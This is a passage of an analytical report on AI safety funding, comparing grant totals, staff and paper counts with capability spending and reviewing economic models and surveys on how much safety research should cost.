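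The same argument applies to automating research. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies of it. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) again gives help with alignment as a reason to build an automated AI researcher, but adds that this does not make rapid self-improvement by AI systems desirable in itself.

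An automated researcher could work on either AGI or AI safety, and the company would decide how to divide the system's time between them. The cost of building the system is therefore poor evidence of safety spending. If OpenAI used such a system for 100 hours and gave 10 of them to alignment, counting the whole cost as safety spending would be misleading.

A stricter approach would count only spending that a company would have skipped if it cared only about sales. This would exclude most training in following instructions, because customers pay for the result. Monitoring that adds costs and brings in no revenue is more likely to count, though it also protects the company from lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Nobody can observe what a company would have done with different motives, so the total would be an estimate rather than an audited figure.

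### Cash and credits for outside researchers

Grants to outsiders are the most visible part of company safety spending. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million that October. Philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, contributed some of this, so the companies gave less than the total. The fund distributed most of the money in 2024 and 2025. It last announced grantees in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down, according to Manifund.

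Google DeepMind joined a 2026 call for research on the safety of many AI agents working together. The funders, who also included Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British agency ARIA, offered up to $10 million in total, with up to $1 million for each successful applicant over one or two years. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contribute to the British government's Alignment Project. The OpenAI Foundation's grants come from the nonprofit, not the company's budget.

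NVIDIA's offer to British researchers is much larger, but it consists of computing. If NVIDIA spreads the $250 million evenly over the five years, researchers will receive $50 million worth of computing a year.

Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026. The money can cover researchers' hours, AI model usage and conference travel, and awards can also include the time of experts on Mercor's platform. Only institutions in the United States and Britain can apply, and startups that sell AI training data, as Mercor does, are not eligible.

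The AI developer Thinking Machines Lab offered grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for adapting AI models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The grants are for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. One suggested experiment would train a model to defend computer systems, then measure whether it had also become better at attacking them. Another suggested topic is how to build safeguards that still work after a user retrains the model.

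| Programme | Announced value | What researchers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum fund, 2023 | Over $10 million, partly from philanthropists | Grants |
| Multi-agent safety call, 2026 | Up to $10 million from five funders | Grants |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | $250 million over five years | Computing |
| Mercor, 2026 | $5 million | Money for research costs and experts' time |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Up to $50,000 per grant | Credits |

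NVIDIA's computing accounts for about 90% of the value in this table. The grants and Mercor's mixed awards total roughly $25 million over several years, and part of that comes from charities and a public agency.

Credits suit a university group that already has staff but cannot afford large experiments. They are much less useful to a new organisation, which cannot pay salaries or rent with them. A researcher with $50,000 in Tinker credits and no other income would still need another funder before starting work. Credits also tie the research to the donor's service, and a group that builds its experiments around that service may become a paying customer when the grant ends.

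## How safety work compares with capability work in money, people and papers

Nobody publishes an official total for AI safety spending, so researchers build their own from grant lists, budgets and guesses. The earliest totals are the easiest to check because two organisations did almost all AI safety work in 2014.

### Field totals since 2014

Those two organisations were Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Together they spent $1.75 million on AI safety in 2014, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017), first published on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had safety programmes and total spending had reached $6.6 million. The figure of about $9 million for 2017 was a forecast from February of that year, which Farquhar called "a very loose guess".

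Farquhar counted only groups that said they were working on the risk from superintelligent machines. He tried to count money in the year researchers spent it rather than the year a funder announced it. For companies, he guessed how much time individual researchers spent on safety and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year.

Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the field since 2022, estimated how much each main source spent on AI safety in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4.3 million. He estimated that safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Conjecture cost $32 million (range $19 million to $54 million), by multiplying each team's size by roughly twice a typical salary. Universities added about $11 million. The total is about $120 million, after subtracting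 the $3.1 million that Open Philanthropy gave to the Long-Term Future Fund.

The essay *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. Coefficient Giving alone reports committing $168 million that year. Coefficient's figure includes security and training, which a narrower count might leave out, but the $100 million estimate was probably too low even when it was published.

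| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending on risks from superintelligence |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same |
| 2017 | $9.1 million | Forecast of the same |
| 2023 | $120 million | Three funds, four companies and universities |
| 2025 | $566 million | Giving by eight funders |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | Expected giving by thirteen funders |

The last two rows are the sums of the columns in Manifund's November 2026 bulletin. From 2017 to 2026 the total grew about 200-fold, or 80% a year. But Farquhar counted a year's spending, while much of the 2026 figure is money committed for several years of work. If the average grant made in 2026 lasts two years, the growth in yearly spending is closer to 100-fold.

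### Correcting the 2026 total

Double counting has little effect on the total. BlueDot Impact expects to give $11 million in 2026, all of which could have come from Coefficient. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps, had sent $2.77 million through Manifund's platform by 1 November. The Long-Term Future Fund is putting about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. These overlaps add up to at most $16 million, less than 1% of the total.

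Counting money for other causes as safety funding has a larger effect on the comparison. The bulletin describes Coefficient's $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks, which could include biosecurity. The figures for the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic also include money for work other than AI safety.

The $100 million figure for Astralis has a different flaw, because it is the amount the foundation plans to raise in 2026. Astralis hopes to grant $100 million in 2027. In its first 18 months it gave out just over $30 million, or about $20 million a year.

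The cautious column below adjusts for these problems. It leaves out a fifth of Coefficient's money and half of Macroscopic's, on the assumption that they go to other causes. It counts a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's money as going to model safety, one of the four subjects of its resilience programme. Longview has withdrawn its $200 million target, so the column uses $120 million, on the assumption that its giving, which doubled the year before, doubles again from $60 million.

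| Funder | Bulletin | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | $800 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | $63 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | $120 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | $50 million |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | $20 million |
| Eight others, less overlaps | $202 million | $186 million |
| Total | $1,852 million | $1,239 million |

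The total depends most on Coefficient. If its whole $1 billion went to AI safety, the cautious estimate would rise to $1.44 billion.

Some philanthropic money is missing from both columns. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025 but is not in the table. Schmidt Sciences supported 21 projects in early 2026 but did not publish their value. Manifund's Trace database lists more than 800 funders, but most must be small, since all the grants it records since 2007 total $3.5 billion.

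Governments add about $97 million a year through the British, American and Canadian testing bodies. The only available figure for companies is the rough illustration of $900 million for safety staff and their computing at four developers. With both included, safety spending in 2026 comes to about $2.2 billion on the cautious estimate and $2.85 billion on the bulletin's figures. Without the company figure, the range is $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion.

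### Ratios to AGI spending

The table below shows how many dollars go to building AI for each dollar of safety funding in 2026, using several measures of AGI spending.

| Spending on building AI | All safety money, $2.85 billion | Cautious total for grants, $1.24 billion | Three government bodies, $97 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing at two developers, $47 billion | 17 | 38 | 490 |
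| All computing at the same two, $79 billion | 28 | 64 | 810 |
| Half of cloud companies' capital spending, $350 billion | 120 | 280 | 3,600 |
| All of that capital spending, $700 billion | 250 | 560 | 7,200 |

The highest ratio in the table is more than 400 times the lowest, although each uses defensible figures. The ratio of 17 compares the most similar activities, since both sides include research computing inside companies. It is too low for the whole industry because the $47 billion covers only two developers' computing, while the safety total includes many more organisations. If adding researchers' pay and other developers' spending doubled the $47 billion, the ratio would be 33, or 42 with the cautious safety total.

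A ratio in the hundreds is also reasonable for comparing society's investment in future AI capacity with its investment in safety. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives a range of $200 to $1,200 of capability spending for each safety dollar and notes that the result depends on how one counts. Dividing the capital spending expected for 2026 by the $566 million of safety grants for 2025 gives 1,200, but this mixes two years, and safety giving may have more than doubled between them.

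Private investment offers a rough comparison over a longer period. According to provisional data from AI Impacts, a research group, equity deals with AI startups were worth about $5 billion in 2016 and were growing by around 50% a year. Farquhar's safety total for that year was $6.6 million, so startups raised about $760 for each dollar spent on safety. In 2025 AI companies raised over $200 billion, half of all technology funding, according to S&P Global (2026). That is close to what nine more years of 50% growth would have produced. Compared with $566 million in safety grants, it is about $350 for each dollar.

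Safety funding seems to have grown somewhat faster than investment in AI companies, though from a tiny base. The comparison is loose because the 2016 safety figure includes company researchers and the 2025 figure does not. Including them in 2025 would make safety funding's growth larger. The gap between the two still widened, from about $5 billion to about $200 billion.

### The ratio of 1 to 10,000

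Writers on AI risk often repeat that the world spends 10,000 times as much on building AI as on making it safe. *Safety Research & Resources*, a page on a wiki about AI risk, credits the ratio to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The same page compares over $100 billion for AGI with about $10 million for safety research in the public sector, a ratio of about 10,000 to 1.

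If the ratio comes from those figures, it compares AGI spending from all sources with only government spending on safety research. It leaves out philanthropists and companies, who pay for most safety work. The ratio could still be a fair criticism of governments, but people usually quote it as a statement about the whole field.

The ratio of 10,000 to 1 between capability and safety spending does not fit the whole field in 2026. If capability spending means the $47 billion spent on research computing, the ratio implies total safety spending of $4.7 million, less than the recruitment company Mercor's commitment alone. If it means the full $700 billion of capital spending, the ratio implies $70 million, less than the planned budget of the UK AI Security Institute.

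It doesn't fit 2016 either, if the comparison is with investment in startups. It would imply safety spending of $500,000, but Farquhar found 13 times as much. The public-sector figure of $10 million is also out of date, since the American testing centre alone can receive that much and its British counterpart has about eight times as much.

### Nirit Weiss-Blatt's totals

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology, adds up similar grants and concludes that the field has too much money. She has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. Fortune (2025) reported that she traces much of the groups' funding to a small circle of donors in the effective altruism movement, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. She estimates that these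 donors have given more than $1 billion. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Open Philanthropy disputed her account.

Weiss-Blatt's totals depend heavily on what she includes. In a post on X, she objected that earlier summaries, which gave totals of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. With that money, she wrote, the totals would be closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute received the $665 million as a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. Its grants in 2025 came to about 1% of that, although it also spends on its own campaigns. The donation belongs in a total of what donors have given, but it would badly distort a total of spending on any one year's work.

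Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map gives a total of $2.879 billion, which includes both past and projected funding. A total of that size is plausible, since the two columns of Manifund's bulletin add up to $2.4 billion for 2025 and 2026 alone. However, it is not an annual budget, and some of the projected money may never arrive.

The $2.879 billion would pay for about three weeks of research computing at Anthropic and OpenAI. This comparison only weakly answers Weiss-Blatt, because her concern is political influence. A few hundred million dollars can pay for a lot of campaigning, and a lawmaker who hears the same warning from twenty groups may not know that they share a donor. Much of the money in these totals, including Coefficient's grant to Resolution, pays for technical work, so testing her claim would require separating advocacy from research and comparing the advocacy spending with what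 AI companies spend on lobbying.

### People

The same researcher can cost very different amounts at different organizations, a problem that staff counts avoid. Farquhar observed that a researcher who moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI might cost about ten times as much without doing ten times as much good. He counted seven research fellows at the largest technical safety group at the end of 2016, and the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at Google DeepMind.

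*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the most widely used recent count, estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTE) worked on AI safety, with 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance, advocacy and similar subjects. Its figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports, to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many staff they had. He listed 70 organisations that do technical safety work and 45 that do other safety work. For groups that work only partly on safety, he guessed the share of staff to count.

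He fitted a growth curve to the technical list and estimated that staff grew by 21% a year. His 2022 model had predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, but he counted 620. Some of the difference may come from better searching, as it did in the surveys of AGI projects. The later list includes organisations founded before 2022, and any that he missed in the first count would look like growth in the second.

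The technical list contains at least one mistake, since Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Readers also pointed out larger problems. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese credited with 25 FTE, thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. Another reader, a technical safety researcher at a university, argued that the count covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it leaves out academics who study the same problems under other names and probably misses many researchers in China. He expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting, and McAleese accepted that the count was a proxy for the size of the field.

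Later figures for a few large employers support that view.

| Employer | McAleese's count, 2025 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | 105 | 373 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 75 | At least 125 |
| Coefficient Giving | 15 | 75 |

The 373 is Parmy Olson's estimate, and McAleese listed nobody at xAI. The 125 combines the institute's technical staff, now more than 100, with the 25 policy staff McAleese counted. Manifund's 75 for Coefficient includes a share of support staff. Using these numbers in McAleese's total and removing the smaller entry for Apart Research raises it to about 1,480. Part of the increase comes from hiring since 2025 and part from a broader definition of safety staff, but nobody has published enough detail to separate the two.

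Other published totals are less informative. *Safety Research & Resources* lists about 650 people for 2023 and 900 for 2024. These figures fall between McAleese's for 2022 and 2025, in steps so even that they may be interpolations rather than separate counts. The same page cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major risks from AI, including people at AI companies and universities. The estimates of 1,100 and several thousand differ mostly because they include different groups of people.

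Capability staff are harder to count, because most AI companies do not separate researchers from other employees. The four developers in Olson's estimate have about 28 other employees for each safety worker. Many of those employees sell products or run offices, so the ratio of capability researchers to safety researchers is probably lower. Dividing the number of other employees at the four companies by all 1,480 safety staff worldwide would give a ratio of about 7, but this compares employees at only four companies with safety staff everywhere.

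The gap in people is smaller than most of the gaps in money. Computing explains much of the difference, because it costs a developer such as Anthropic more than its staff do. A nonprofit may have as many good researchers as a company team but only a tiny fraction of its chips, which would leave it unable to run many of the same experiments.

### Papers

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI articles published from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over that period, but AI research as a whole also grew quickly.

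The observatory used machine-learning software to classify articles by their titles and abstracts, since no team could read hundreds of thousands of them. Even a low error rate can distort the count for a category this small. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 AI articles are about safety. If the software finds 160 of them and wrongly adds 1% of the other 9,800, it will report 258 safety articles, or 2.6% instead of 2%. More than a third of those 258 would be about something else.

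The data behind the 2% share also end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they miss most of today's research on the safety of chatbots and AI agents. If companies keep their best capability methods secret but publish their safety research, safety's share of papers will be higher than its share of the work.

Safety articles attracted more attention per article from other researchers than AI articles in general. The observatory found that they had been cited 33 times on average, compared with 16 for all AI articles. A few very popular papers can raise an average like this, and capability researchers may cite a safety paper only because they used its test or dataset.

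## How much economists and researchers say should be spent

The ratio of AGI spending to safety spending can show a shortfall only if there is a standard for how much safety work should be done. No official standard exists. In a White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies committed to monitor their models. But the economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the accord does not set an amount of computing for safety research.

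The simplest standard is a fixed share, and in 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's R&D costs in the first half of 2026 would have been about $3.2 billion, more than any of the estimates above for the whole safety field over a full year. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026, though this relies on best-effort labelling of the work.

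A fixed share is easy to check but doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is or what the money could achieve. Economists instead look for the point where another dollar of safety spending prevents less than a dollar's worth of harm.

### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American government agencies place on a life when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. This is more than the United States' annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over the ten or twenty years before the danger arrives, it is roughly 5% to 10% of income a year.

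That is the most people should pay to eliminate the risk entirely. How much they should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, so Jones built a model to account for this.

A typical person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption, *c*, and safety spending, *x*. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, worth *V*, and the factor β discounts that value because it lies in the future. The person chooses *x* to maximise

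*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

where *u* is the satisfaction from consumption. Spending should rise until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in safety:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

Jones rewrites this condition using *s*, the share of income that goes to safety:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × (value of remaining life ÷ consumption)

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum. With a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of average consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

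For his main results, he replaces the constant η with a curve on which some of the risk cannot be removed and the rest shrinks exponentially as spending grows. He then runs 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain number from a range.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no safety spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
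| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the baseline case, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The average across the simulations is 8.1%. Spending at least 1% is worthwhile in 65% of them, and the best amount is zero in 33%, mostly where the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

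### A problem with the units

The published percentages cannot be right as they stand. Jones allows for discounting and for the years of life that pass before the danger arrives, which together reduce the value of a life to about 120 years of consumption. In the baseline case, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk. Jones himself calculates that removing that half is worth 0.5% of 120 years, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which is more than twice that value, and it would remove only two-thirds of the removable risk.

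The cause appears to be mismatched units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones sets income over the ten-year period equal to 1, but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. Measured in ten-year units, a life is worth 12, not 120. The first dollar of safety spending then prevents about 42 cents' worth of harm at the baseline, so the best amount to spend is zero.

A result from computer security supports the correction. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the optimal amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The same limit holds for the exponential curve Jones uses. Here the limit would be 37% of 0.6 years of GDP, or about 2.2% of GDP a year for ten years.

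The table below recalculates several of Jones's cases with matching units.

| Case | Jones's result, share of GDP a year | With matching units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | About 3% to 5% |

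In the last row, Jones adds a future population the size of today's and values each newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old. That roughly triples the value extinction would destroy. The corrected figure is a range because it depends on how one scales the value of future lives. This modest concern for the future raises the recommended spending from zero to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Counting many generations would raise it further.

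A larger risk has a similar effect. With matching units and the other baseline assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. These amounts match Jones's published results for risks a tenth as large, because the condition for the best amount depends on the risk multiplied by the value of life. Most of his simulations, which stop at a 2% risk, would give zero spending.

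### The first dollars

The simple version of the model still supports much more spending than there is now. About 340 million Americans at $10 million each come to $3.4 quadrillion, so a 1% risk of losing them all is an expected loss of $34 trillion. If η is 0.01, raising safety spending by 1% prevents $3.4 billion of that loss. The extra 1% costs that much when total spending is $340 billion, or $34 billion a year over ten years. Discounting, and the years of life that pass in the meantime, would lower this by about a third. With or without that reduction, the figure is many times the $2.2 billion to $2.85 billion estimated above for 2026, and it counts only people in the United States.

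The two versions give different answers because they assume different benefits from the first dollars spent. On Jones's exponential curve, the first billion dollars a year does hardly more good than the hundredth billion, while with a constant η it does about a hundred times as much. The second pattern is more plausible in a field that still has cheap, obvious projects, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. But nobody has measured the curve, and the value of 0.01 is Jones's guess.

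### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Philanthropists usually have a fixed budget, so they need to compare problems more than they need a national total. They can use the formula given earlier, which multiplies a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness.

Suppose solving problem A is worth 100 units. It receives $1 billion a year, and doubling that would solve 1% of it. Solving problem B is worth only 20 units, but it receives $100 million a year, and doubling that would solve 5% of it. Doubling either budget gains one unit, but it costs $1 billion for A and $100 million for B, so the next dollar does about ten times as much good in B, even though solving A is worth five times as much.

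People who use the method often assume logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of resources achieves the same amount. Holding η constant, as in Jones's simple condition, is close to the same assumption. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the field's size. AI safety had about $1.75 million in 2014 and has at least $1.24 billion in 2026, so under this assumption an extra dollar would have done about 700 times as much good in 2014 as it would now.

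That figure depends heavily on the assumed relationship between resources and progress. If progress grew with the square root of resources, the 2014 dollar would be only about 27 times as valuable. If every dollar achieved the same amount, there would be no difference.

The method also needs an estimate of tractability, which is the hardest part to supply. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI. According to its abstract, they favoured work on early warning and monitoring, including tests for dangerous capabilities and oversight of AI agents. Ratings like these can help a funder choose between projects, but they do not show how much risk a million dollars removes, so they cannot settle how large the field should be.

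### Dividing a company's computing

A company with a fixed stock of chips has to take computing for safety from other uses. In Gan's model, the company divides its computing among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A regulator wants to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator may not reduce customers' service by more than a set amount or delay any stage of AI progress by more than 12 months.

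The model covers the period from when AI can do a programmer's work to when it far surpasses the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate.

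Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. At the starting point, where safety gets 5% of computing, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing because it comes from sources such as watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling that share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

In Gan's main case, customers give up 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the 18 months.

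| Division of computing | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, most safety work early | 50% | Over a third at first, later 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

Early safety work reduces the danger more than later work because the knowledge it produces reduces risk from then on, and because customers lose less while models are weak and chips are few. Larger sacrifices reduce the danger further, but with diminishing returns. If customers give up 34.5% of the value of their service, the probability falls to 36%, and if they give up twice as much, it falls only to 30%.

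The company could instead take the computing from capability research. Moving one percentage point delays the end of the period by about three days. At Gan's comparison point, this removes 25% more danger than taking the same computing from customers, because safety researchers have longer to learn before each new capability arrives. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when the period ends.

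The cheaper source of computing depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If they could use more than 63.5% of all computing after the period ends, delay costs them a lot, and it is cheaper to take the computing from customers now. If they could use less, some of it should come from capability research as well. In the model, the same is true if capability research already uses more than 64% of the company's computing. Anthropic spent at least 73% of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on things other than serving paying customers, which suggests slowing capability research. But that share includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

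The answer also depends on how much customers value extra computing, how strongly research speed responds to computing, and how productive safety research is. If safety research yielded no knowledge at all, moving computing to it from capability research would make a catastrophe more likely, because the world would spend longer with dangerous models.

Gan's model finds the cheapest way to pay for safety, but it assumes the amount, an 11.5% sacrifice. Justifying that figure would require putting a value on the lives at stake, as Jones does.

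### What AI researchers say

The largest survey to ask AI researchers directly whether safety gets enough attention dates from October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues the year before. It offered each person $50 and received responses from 2,778 of 18,459 working addresses (15%). The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to answer.

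*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% of a random subset of 1,329 surveyed AI researchers thought society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it does now. The survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI rather than improving its capabilities.

The proportion had grown since 2016, when it was 47%. It was 68% both in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey that defined safety differently, and in AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

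*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats the 70% as a sign of "systemic underinvestment", but the answers don't support a claim that strong. Respondents did not say how much more they wanted or what society should give up to pay for it. They were also comparing with 2023, when safety funding was a small fraction of what it is now, so someone who answered "more" then could think today's amount is enough.

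Respondents were less enthusiastic elsewhere in the survey. After reading a summary of the alignment problem, they did not generally think it more valuable to work on at present than other problems in AI, although 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and larger survey, which asked respondents what one thing about AI worried them most but did not repeat the question about priority. The paper analyses 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire; the analysed responses came from about 4% of those invited. Of those who answered the question about their main worry, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious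 use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the field's focus on speculative long-term dangers. They counted alignment and control separately, at 4.0%, which makes that group look somewhat smaller than it is. A person can also worry most about misinformation and still want more research on preventing a catastrophe. The survey is better evidence against spending the whole safety budget on extinction risk than against increasing that budget. They also cite a smaller survey of 475 members of an AI society, in which 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

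### Invented probabilities

Critics object that a calculation like Jones's bases a budget on a guess. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers gave AI Impacts a probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Their median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. With matching units, Jones's model gives no spending at the bottom of that range and a large part of the economy at the top. Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In a related study that Grace and colleagues describe, this changed the public's estimates of extinction risk by nearly six orders of magnitude.

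Some economists also question whether the danger exists. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work of this kind because it "takes for granted" that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

One reply is to work backwards from current spending to the beliefs that would justify it. With η at 0.01, a total of $2.85 billion a year is right if the risk is about 0.1%. Anyone who puts the risk at 1% and still thinks that total is enough must believe safety money is roughly ten times less effective than Jones supposed. This makes the disagreement specific, though it does not show which number is correct. It also shows that people can want more spending without believing disaster is likely.

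### Unknown returns

Estimates of the effect of spending are harder to defend than estimates of the size of the risk, because far fewer people have tried to make them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI over three rounds, during which they saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards in place, only five risks were still above 10%.

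The experts evidently believe that effort would help. But the safeguards include laws and company practices as well as research, and the study did not estimate their cost. It also counted any loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic, so these probabilities cannot replace the extinction risk in Jones's model.

### Safety spending that speeds up AI

Safety research can also make AI more capable, so more funding for it could bring the danger closer. In Gan's test of this, the regulator chose a fixed division of computing before knowing how safety research works. If safety work did not advance capability, the probability of catastrophe at the main budget was within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest achievable, but if it did, the probability could be 5.9 points higher than under a fully informed choice. It would therefore be worth paying to find out which safety projects also improve capability.

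Some economists doubt that faster progress is always more dangerous, because it can bring effective safety technology sooner. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress.

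## News coverage and search interest

News outlets publish far more about AI in general than about AGI or the risk of an AI catastrophe. However, the largest counts of articles do not extend past 2024, so they do not include September 2026, when warnings of human extinction became a leading news story.

### Counting articles

Researchers usually start by searching a database of news articles for AI-related terms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for 41 terms. The search found 1,218,058 articles in English from January 2022 to October 2024, or about 36,000 a month. This total includes company and technical blogs, and it counts articles that mention a search term only once.

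The researchers kept only articles from national news outlets, which cut the list to 235,636. They then removed outlets without a usable rating of political leaning, leaving 163,314 articles. Their software could retrieve only 42,853 of these, because many of the others were behind paywalls or no longer online. The final sample therefore provides little information about subscription newspapers.

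The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the articles and list any negative effects of AI they mentioned. It found at least one negative effect in 16,312 articles (38%). Other studies found quite different shares.

| Study | What it counted | Share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024), 91,930 articles | Negative effects of AI | 19.1% |
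| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Negative effects of AI | 38% |
| *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), before ChatGPT | Language related to danger | 37.7% |
| The same study, after ChatGPT | Language related to danger | 44.8% |

The last two figures are high partly because the method detected danger by matching particular words. The word "problem" accounted for 82% of the matches in one category, and it rarely referred to AI itself. The rise from 37.7% to 44.8% is more informative than either figure alone, because the same method produced both.

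### Catastrophic risk and AGI

Allaham and colleagues also sorted the harms into categories. An article could appear in more than one.

| Type of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles that reported harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
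| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
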